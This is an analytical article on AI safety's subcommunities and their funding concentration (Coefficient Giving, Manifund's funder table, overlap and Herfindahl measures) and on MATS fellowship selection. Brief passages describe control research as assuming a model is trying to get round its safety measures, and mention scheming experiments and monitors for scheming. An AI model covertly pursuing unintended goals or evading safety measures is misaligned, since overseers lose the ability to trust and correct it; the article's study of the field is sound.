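# Shared funders and shared training as ties between AI safety communities

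## The groups, the money and the training programmes

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It developed largely outside universities, in non-profits, on internet forums and later inside AI companies. Its several groups differ in method and often in outlook, but many of them receive money from the same philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Many of their staff also attended the same few training programmes. Both ties are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to say whether the groups hold the same beliefs, and whether the money and the training have anything to do with that.

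Even the boundaries of the field are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They also show that people in the field often talk as though AI safety meant catastrophic risk from future systems, and treat the rest as marginal. Coefficient Giving and the training programmes mostly follow the narrower usage. The choice of definition influences who reads whom, who works with whom, and whom politicians consult as experts.

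### The subcommunities

A subcommunity is a group within AI safety with its own methods, outlets and typical employers. Alignment theorists study the mathematics and philosophy of agency, including what it means for a system to have a goal, or to keep that goal when it modifies itself. They hope their results will help people align systems far more capable than today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded their first institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. MIRI now also works on how governments could verify an international agreement to restrain AI.

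Interpretability researchers break existing neural networks into components and try to work out what each one computes. The research organisation Timaeus, for example, studies how this internal structure forms during training. Evaluators test what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, usually from the outside, as the non-profit METR does with the most advanced models. Control researchers assume, as a worst case, that a model is already trying to get round its safety measures, and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Redwood Research pioneered this approach.

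The largest technical group probably works inside AI companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people at Anthropic and most of its competitors adjust models' behaviour through training. The figure is rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. Industry pays for this work. University groups are smaller. The best known is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded. It studies how machines could learn what people want while remaining unsure of it.

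Governance scholars study what governments and companies should do about AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for instance, compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. Campaigners try to persuade the public and legislators. The Future of Life Institute has organised open letters on AI since 2015.

These people disagree about a good deal. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer models in detail) "misguided" and blames it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of that work. Other researchers doubt the experiments that test models for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's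 makers did not intend. They compare these experiments with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, which went wrong partly because of confirmation bias, and note that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers.

The groups also pursue different strategies. Some people at MIRI work towards an international agreement on restraint, while some at Anthropic help to train the next model. Company researchers often get better access to advanced models, but communications and legal staff may vet what they publish. Researchers at non-profits tend to have less access but more freedom to publish. Researchers also disagree about when a result is finished. Some post their findings on a forum within days because they find three months of conference review too slow, but critics in academia complain that this leads newcomers to rediscover existing methods.

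### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The funder and the researchers knew each other through two overlapping movements before there was much of a field. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers, and compare causes by scale, neglect and tractability. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. Its forum, LessWrong, became a gathering place for alignment researchers.

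GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, belonged to the first of these worlds. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, were setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for guidance. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the organisation's origins to that meeting. The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project to find the best use of very large sums in any cause. In 2017 Open Philanthropy staff wrote that they had felt "deeply aligned on values and mission" with the couple.

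Coefficient Giving's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists conversations GiveWell had in 2011 with MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. GiveWell had these conversations partly because its audience was strongly interested in MIRI. In 2013 Karnofsky and two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), discussed strategy with MIRI.

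Karnofsky encountered the argument about AI risk in 2007 but remained a sceptic for years, mainly because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he had assumed the experts had good reasons not to worry, but came to think that no academic field was responsible for the question. He also came to regard effective altruists as the nearest thing his organisation had to a natural "peer group". He says this change in his views was a major factor in the decision to fund AI safety.

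The funding began in 2015, when the Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs) helped pay for a research grant programme at the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk put up most of the money. A year later, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause would be a major priority. He observed that few organisations already worked on it, that most of these had links to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning. He said one risk of the decision was an "echo chamber", in which close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced the funder's views. Open Philanthropy tried to counter this by seeking out AI researchers it did not know well, especially sceptics. It asked for 35 conversations, got 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. This result is less reassuring because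 a few of the prominent researchers Karnofsky thought likely to be sceptics declined to talk.

Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and by mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals. For most of that time it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark a move towards advising many donors. It reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of this outside money went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the change had gone less far in AI safety.

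Within AI safety, the grants go to nearly all the subcommunities. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) names grantees including Redwood Research, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank RAND and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development. Two groups with the same funder have a shared-funder tie, even if their work has little in common. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it holds "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in the field.

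Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the training. In 2016, Karnofsky listed fellowships among the things to fund, as part of "pipeline building". MATS, the best documented fellowship, brings newcomers to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks of research under an established mentor, with a stipend and the chance of a paid extension. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counts 631 participants since late 2021 and names alumni employers in almost every subcommunity, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR, MIRI, RAND and Coefficient Giving itself.

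Groups have a shared-training tie when their members took the same fellowship or course, or had the same mentor, and one person's career can create several such ties. Thomas Larsen studied alignment theory at MATS, continued the work at MIRI, and left to found an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy. Larsen then became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and a guest manager at a grantmaking fund.

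Some ties would not appear in a list of grants or alumni. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that most people it spoke to thought the field handled such relationships in good faith. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder and paid for Arb Research's survey, so the shared-funder tie extends to people who map and criticise the field.

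### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Political scientists have a concept for experts whose agreement gives them a voice in policy. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

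1. Values: normative beliefs that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs: an analysis of what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results.
3. Tests of validity: criteria, set within the group, for weighing and accepting claims to knowledge.
4. A policy aim: a common set of practices directed at a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

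An epistemic community shares both values and causal beliefs. Interest groups and social movements share values but not causal beliefs, while a profession shares causal beliefs and a body of knowledge but not values. Economists as a whole are therefore a profession, though Keynesians may form an epistemic community. As a behavioural test, Haas proposed that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. His example is whaling, where he separates the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby.

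Haas thought that when people in different countries work together on a common policy agenda, and no material interest binds them, this strongly suggests an epistemic community. AI safety groups with the same funder share a material interest, so their cooperation is not evidence of that kind. Haas also held that institutional ties and informal networks strengthen members' commitments and make them less likely to recant. A fellowship or a circle of colleagues could therefore sustain a belief without having created it.

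AI safety could still be an epistemic community despite the quarrels between its subcommunities. Haas expected intense debate within such communities, and in the same special issue Adler (1992) argued that the Cold War arms control community was several factions with common ground against their rivals. It is unclear how much common ground is enough. Most later scholars looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, as Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, so their work helps little with a field as mixed as AI safety.

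### Three explanations of the ties

Suppose that an interpretability group, a control group and a governance institute all tell a minister that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that all three depend on grants from Coefficient Giving. One explanation is influence, meaning that the ties created the shared belief because money, mentors or colleagues changed what these people think, study or say. Another is selection, meaning that they already held the belief, and the funder, the fellowship and the employer picked them partly for that reason. The remaining possibility is patronage, meaning that the groups continue because the same funder pays for them. The tie would then be little evidence of what they believe, and they may agree on hardly anything beyond this warning.

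The explanations can all be true of different people, and none of them implies that the warning is false. The evidence may have persuaded people before they got a grant. Researchers can also influence funders. MIRI held its views long before Open Philanthropy existed, and Karnofsky, the funder, was the one who changed his mind. But we can infer little from that history about the hundreds of people who have since entered the field through programmes that Open Philanthropy supports.

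Governments have a practical reason to care about these ties. According to Haas, they turn to experts when a problem is too uncertain and technical for them to judge, which is also when they are least able to check the advice. AI safety groups are already among those experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has taken up the control research that Redwood began, a MATS alumnus leads one of its teams, and the British government has cited Epoch AI's work. If several such organisations give the same advice, an official will naturally count it as several separate opinions.

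That count could be far off. Suppose each of five organisations is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. If they judge independently, five warnings multiply the odds of danger by 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If influence is complete and all five repeat the judgement of one funder or mentor, the odds only double. Strict selection makes the count even less informative. A funder who looks for five groups that already believe in the danger will probably find them whether or not it is real, so the number of warnings hardly changes the odds, and the official has to go by the arguments. Under patronage alone, the groups reached their views separately and would say the same on someone else's money. Their warnings should be counted separately, and an official who dismissed them as one lobby because they share a funder would be ignoring evidence.

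## Shared funders: how the tie is measured and how concentrated the money is

Some politicians already treat shared funding as proof of a single lobby. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and estimates that they have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI.

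A list of donors like this shows that the groups have funders in common, but not how much of each group's budget those funders pay, or whether two of the groups share more funders than any two groups in a small field would. Anyone with a good enough list of grants could work out both.

### From a list of grants to a network of groups

Two groups have a shared-funder tie in a given period if at least one funder pays part of both their budgets during it. The period matters because large grants often cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) lists $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an average of about $23 million a year for Epoch AI and more than $35 million a year for Redwood.

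To find the ties, put the groups in the rows of a table and the funders in the columns, and enter the share of each group's budget that each funder pays. Here is an invented case:

| Group | Funder A | Funder B | Funder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Y | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Z | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The simplest method is to count common funders. X and Y share funder A, X and Z share funder B, and Y and Z share none. If we draw a line between any two groups with a common funder, the table becomes a network with X linked to Y and Z. The two lines look the same, although A provides most of X's funding and B provides only a fifth.

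Weighting the lines by budget share separates them. For each funder, take the smaller of the two groups' shares, and then add these up over all funders:

overlap(i, j) = Σ_f min(s_if, s_jf)

Here s_if is the share of group i's budget that comes from funder f. Funder A provides 80% of X's budget and 50% of Y's, so it adds the smaller share, 0.5, to their overlap. B and C add nothing because each funds only one of the two groups, so the total is 0.5. X and Z share only funder B, which provides 20% of X's budget and 100% of Z's, so their overlap is 0.2. Y and Z share no funder, so their overlap is 0.

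Overlap runs from 0, for groups with no common funder, to 1, for groups that get their money from the same funders in the same proportions. Multiplying the shares, instead of taking the smaller one, would give a score of only 0.5 to two groups that each got half their money from funder A and half from funder C, even though their funding has the same proportions.

Overlap does not depend on size, so a two-person project and a large think tank would score 1 if A paid for both in full. It is also symmetric, so X and Z have a single overlap of 0.2, even though X would lose a fifth of its budget if B withdrew and Z would lose all of its budget.

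Real tables have a lot of gaps. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, include:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown
- the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum manages

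The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, an evaluator, as a grantee funded to build monitors for scheming. FAR.AI and Apollo Research therefore have at least one funder in common. Neither of these announcements gives funding shares, so the overlap can't be calculated from them.

US non-profits publish their total revenue in tax filings, but most may withhold their donors' names, so outsiders often know a budget's size but only some of its sources. Counting only the traced money therefore gives a minimum for the overlap, and the true figure could be higher by up to the sum of the two untraced shares. If 10% of X's budget and 15% of Y's came from unknown sources, a measured overlap of 0.5 could be as high as 0.75.

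### Ties that chance alone would produce

Coefficient Giving funds so many groups that a plain count of common funders is nearly useless. If one funder supports all 40 groups in a field, each of the 780 possible pairs has a common funder, so every pair is linked in the network. These links all result from the same funder supporting everyone, so they don't show whether interpretability researchers are closer to evaluators than to governance scholars.

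The problem remains if the funder misses a few groups. If it supports 90% of them, picked at random, both groups in a pair will have its funding about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Finding that 80% of pairs of one interpretability group and one governance group share this funder is therefore not evidence of a special link between the two subcommunities.

Smaller funders produce accidental ties too. If each group has two of them, picked at random from ten equally popular ones, two groups have no funder in common with probability 28/45, so about 38% of pairs share at least one by chance. The figure is higher if some of the ten give to many more groups than others.

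One partial remedy is to delete the biggest funder's column and see which lines remain. Another is to give a shared funder less weight the more groups it supports, since sharing a funder with three other groups is more distinctive than sharing one with three hundred. Using budget shares also helps but is not enough by itself, because if Coefficient Giving paid 60% of every group's budget, every pair would have an overlap of at least 0.6.

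A proper test compares the real network with a thousand shuffled versions of it. Each version reassigns the grants at random but keeps the number of groups that each funder supports and the number of funders that each group has. If interpretability and governance groups share funders more often in the real network than in nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Funders' interest in both kinds of work would be a better explanation, though the test could not show whether the groups had come to agree about anything.

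### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) ran tests of this kind on a different tie, co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how often people in AI safety write papers with people in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords and used a language model to remove papers that only mentioned safety or ethics in passing, which left 6,442.

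Authors whose papers matched only safety keywords were classed as safety researchers, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as ethics researchers, and everyone else as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations fell within safety or within ethics.

Two tests checked whether chance could explain why 83.1% of ties fall within a camp. The first kept the network fixed and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. The second kept each author's number of ties but randomly redrew the ties themselves. Each test ran for 1,000 rounds, and such a high figure almost never came up. With two camps of roughly equal size, chance alone would put about half of the ties within a camp.

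However, the overall figure describes fewer people than it seems to. The paper also gives separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. If the calculation leaves out all collaborations with mixed authors, who publish in both fields, the three figures fit together exactly. Mixed authors make up 51% of this network, so the sharp split is among the remaining 49%, who publish in only one field.

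The comparison with chance also weakens one of the paper's most striking results. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but they still lie on 52.9% of such paths when the labels are shuffled. Most of their apparent role as brokers between the fields comes from having a great many co-authors, and very little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

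Another result holds up better under comparison. In 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, the two can reach each other within five steps in the network, against 21.5% when the labels are random. But the figure is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so some of the distance between the camps seems to reflect how thinly connected ethics research is.

Roytburg and Miller mention separate "funding streams" among the things that sustain the divide, but they collected no data on funding. Their study also shows little about ties inside AI safety, because they counted AI governance keywords under ethics and left out preprints and the forum posts in which alignment theorists publish much of their work.

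Co-authors can have different funders, and Coefficient Giving supports interpretability researchers and governance scholars who will never write a paper together. Other ties appear in neither co-authorship nor funding records. For example, METR has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, according to Transformer. Papers often name their funders in the acknowledgements, so someone could add funders to a network like Roytburg and Miller's and see how much co-authorship and shared funding overlap.

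### How concentrated the money is

Overlap describes a pair of groups. For the field as a whole, the usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of all the money. The index is 1 if one funder provides everything and 0.25 if four funders give equal amounts (4 × 0.25²). Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. If one funder gives 70% of the money and three others give 10% each, the index is 0.52 and the effective number of funders is 1.9, although there are four. US competition authorities use the same index for markets and treat anything above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

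The index does not show which groups have ties. With two funders of equal size, it is 0.5 whether each funder pays for its own half of the groups or both pay half of every group's budget. But in the first case groups in different halves have an overlap of 0, while in the second every pair has an overlap of 1.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, has the fullest recent figures on AI safety funding. Manifund runs a public platform for small grants and lists itself among the funders in the bulletin's table.

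| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation (owns a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises wealthy donors and runs funds) | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
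| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its main grant round, already announced |
| Lightcone Commons (evaluators who advise several donors) | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (several donors) | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
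| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (runs AI safety courses) | $0 | $11M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor Jan Beckers) | no figure | $10M | A pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | An estimate, from its predecessor's remaining money |
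| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, although its giving more than doubles. The index falls from 0.54 to 0.33, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. The index would still be nearly twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Several of the numbers are uncertain, and errors in the largest ones matter most because the index squares them. Manifund calculated Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure by adding $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures support the 2026 entry but suggest the 2025 entry may be too high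 for a like-for-like comparison.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large entries. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview stated a goal of $200 million but has since taken the page down, and now expects only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation plans to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026, but its goal of $100 million in grants is for 2027, so its 2026 grants may well be lower.

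Manifund puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $40 million in the bulletin and $25 million in its own grants database. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry is more reliable because the fund has already published its recommendations. The six smallest entries for 2026 together make up about 5% of the total, so errors in them have little effect on the index.

Here is how the results change under other assumptions:

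| Assumption | Largest share, 2025 → 2026 | Index | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as listed | 72% → 54% | 0.54 → 0.33 | 1.8 → 3.0 |
| Leave out the two funders with no figure for 2025 | 72% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.37 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 | 69% → 54% | 0.50 → 0.33 | 2.0 → 3.0 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | 72% → 62% | 0.54 → 0.42 | 1.8 → 2.4 |
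| Treat Longview and Coefficient Giving as one funder | 83% → 65% | 0.69 → 0.45 | 1.4 → 2.2 |

Concentration falls under all of these assumptions, and Coefficient Giving still has more than half the money in 2026. The size of the fall is much less certain. If the OpenAI Foundation is excluded, the fall is only a little over half as large.

The last row of the table treats Longview and Coefficient Giving as one funder, which would be right if Longview's advisers always recommended what Coefficient Giving's grantmakers would have chosen. The index would then be 0.69 in 2025 and 0.45 in 2026. Coefficient Giving has said that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently of it. It credits the fund with backing technical safety work before its own staff had caught up, which is some evidence that the fund's managers make their own judgements. There is no similar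 example for Longview. Comparing Longview's grants with Coefficient Giving's would help, but Longview publishes few details about its grants.

### Common money behind separate funds

So far, "funder" has meant the organisation that sends the money, but many of these organisations get their money from one another or from the same people. Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row of its table.

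Some funders give money through other grantmakers. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers, along with money to support it. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total. If it pools all its money, at least 36 cents of every dollar it grants comes from Coefficient Giving. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These came to $1.75 million of the roughly $5.9 million that moved through Manifund in 2025, and the bulletin counts them in both funders' rows.

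Regranting can transform the network. Return to groups X, Y and Z, and suppose that funder B gets half of its money from funder A. Z, which seemed to depend wholly on B, now gets half its budget from A at one remove. X gets 90% from A (80% directly and 10% through B) and 10% from B's other donors. The overlaps become:

| Pair | By immediate funder | By original source |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
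| X and Z | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 0.5 |

Y and Z, which had no funder in common, now have as strong a tie as X and Y. FAR.AI's list of supporters may contain an example. It includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which is itself a grantee of Coefficient Giving, so some of the money that seems to come from a separate source could be Coefficient Giving's.

Two funds can also share a donor even if neither funds the other. Of the $63.1 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. A group with one grant from this fund and another from Coefficient Giving appears to have two funders, but Moskovitz may have provided much of the money for both.

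Tallinn and Moskovitz also both back Lightcone Commons. When Oliver Habryka announced it in July 2026, tentative pledges totaled about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. That total is roughly half of what Lightcone Commons now expects to move, and the site does not identify the donors behind the rest.

These common donors make little difference for the field as a whole. If all of Coefficient Giving's money is attributed to Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which overstates their share, then adding Moskovitz's money in the two other funds and combining Tallinn's raises the 2026 index only from 0.33 to 0.35. The change is small because Coefficient Giving is so large that another $34 million adds little. A common donor could matter a great deal for a small group whose two grants both come from one fortune.

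Counting by donor is right for assessing who could stop paying, while counting by whoever chooses the grants is right for assessing whose opinions shape the field. The two counts can differ sharply. For example, Moskovitz's money funds both Coefficient Giving's grants and part of a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, but the round used twelve part-time recommenders, whose judgement may be largely separate from that of Coefficient Giving's staff.

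Conversely, grants from different funders can reflect linked decisions. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. If they follow its advice, a list of grants will name more than 20 donors who all relied on Coefficient Giving's judgement. Coefficient Giving also sometimes offers to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, which links the two funders' decisions even if each assessed the group independently.

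Some of the people who judge applications work for several funds. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and one of the fund's advisers are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. The director of Schmidt's AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The funds can still disagree, but the effective number of 3.0 is too high because it counts each row in the table as a separate judge.

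The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Moskovitz and Tallinn, like the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies, have much of their wealth tied to AI. He gives no figures for their holdings. If he is right, a collapse in the value of AI companies would hit several of the largest funders at once, and having more funders would protect grantees less than the index suggests.

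### What the grant lists leave out

Public records leave out a large part of the network. By 1 November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts, yet Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to AI safety in August alone. According to Manifund, the missing grants include $70 million for Redwood Research and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation that is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grantee. A network without these grants would not connect Resolution to any other Coefficient Giving grantee.

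Staff also add old grants late and sometimes change their dates or categories. In the second half of September 2026, Coefficient Giving's published total for catastrophic-risk grants in 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million. A network drawn a month later could therefore differ from an earlier one even if funders had made no new grants.

Manifund's grants database, Trace, is the most promising data source for building a full network. It covers $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and that the totals for funders who do not report are its best guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9% of the estimated $47 million is broken down into individual grants. The rest can be included in measures of concentration but not in a table matching groups to funders, because nobody outside the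 fund knows who received it.

The bulletin's table mostly leaves out money from governments and companies. The UK AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as some of the philanthropic funds. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. At about $50 million a year, that would be one of the larger entries in the table.

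The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Arb Research roughly counts more than 500 people who adjust models' behaviour at these companies. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be $250 million, as much as the OpenAI Foundation's entry. Adding it would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total from 54% to about 48%. Most of these people would have no shared-funder tie to the non-profits, because their employers pay them out of revenue and investment, but some did the same fellowships as the non-profits' staff.

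## Shared training: how fellowships connect the groups

Two groups have a shared-training tie when members of both had the same fellowship, course or mentor, even if the groups have no common funder. For example, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic and an evaluator at METR have this tie if they spent the same summer at MATS, although a company pays one and a non-profit pays the other.

Grants provide money, sometimes with conditions. Fellowships also teach fellows a way of doing research, introduce them to other people in the field and give them a mentor who can write them a reference. Some fellows would have come for those benefits alone. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

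A group that changes funders loses its old shared-funder ties, but its staff still know the people they trained with. Training ties belong to individuals, so a group can lose one when a single employee resigns.

### MATS from application to first job

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026.

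In the general MATS application, applicants describe their background, give some written answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. They can choose any number of seven tracks. Two are for empirical and theoretical research, and the others cover biosecurity, the security of computer systems, policy and governance, forecasting and strategy, and starting organisations or otherwise building up the field. Applicants to the Empirical track then take one or two further tests, of research taste and of coding.

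Next they apply to streams. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a piece of work, and rank the people they want. Applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer. One person can be a candidate for theory, control and governance at once until the offer places them in one stream.

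The summer 2026 round used an earlier version of this process, in which a language model screened the first forms and scored the later ones against rubrics. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
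| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

These applicants chose about 1.6 tracks on average. Of the 126 who got offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, and 17 policy and strategy; some people chose more than one. The cohort was therefore mostly technical researchers of different kinds, with a much smaller governance group.

The table comes from 31 unsigned analyses on a website separate from MATS's own. They use application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider would not normally have, and they include recommendations for the next selection round, so they are probably an internal working document. Their counts are more reliable than their written conclusions, which sometimes contradict the tables beside them.

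MATS (2026), the overview of the set, finds that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. The subcommunities therefore differ in whom they admit, before any training begins.

An existing tie to the field also helps an applicant get a new one. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted a place on a mentor's ranking better than any other type of reference. It only modestly predicted how mentors later rated the fellow, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that association. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the application also scored how closely a person's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, so admission may filter for opinions as well as ability.

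Luck probably also affects who gets in. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how well they then did. Mentors rate only the people they admitted, who tend to have similar applications, so the relation would likely be weak even if the test were good. Still, applicants near the cutoff who get in, and so gain a mentor and acquaintances, may differ little from those who don't.

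Once the fellowship starts, fellows work full-time on a research project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. Fellows learn methods mainly in these meetings, which are also where the subcommunities are most separate. An empirical fellow typically aims for a paper, while a governance fellow may write a public report and talk to policymakers. MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes a stream in which two mentors expect to see a piece of work every week.

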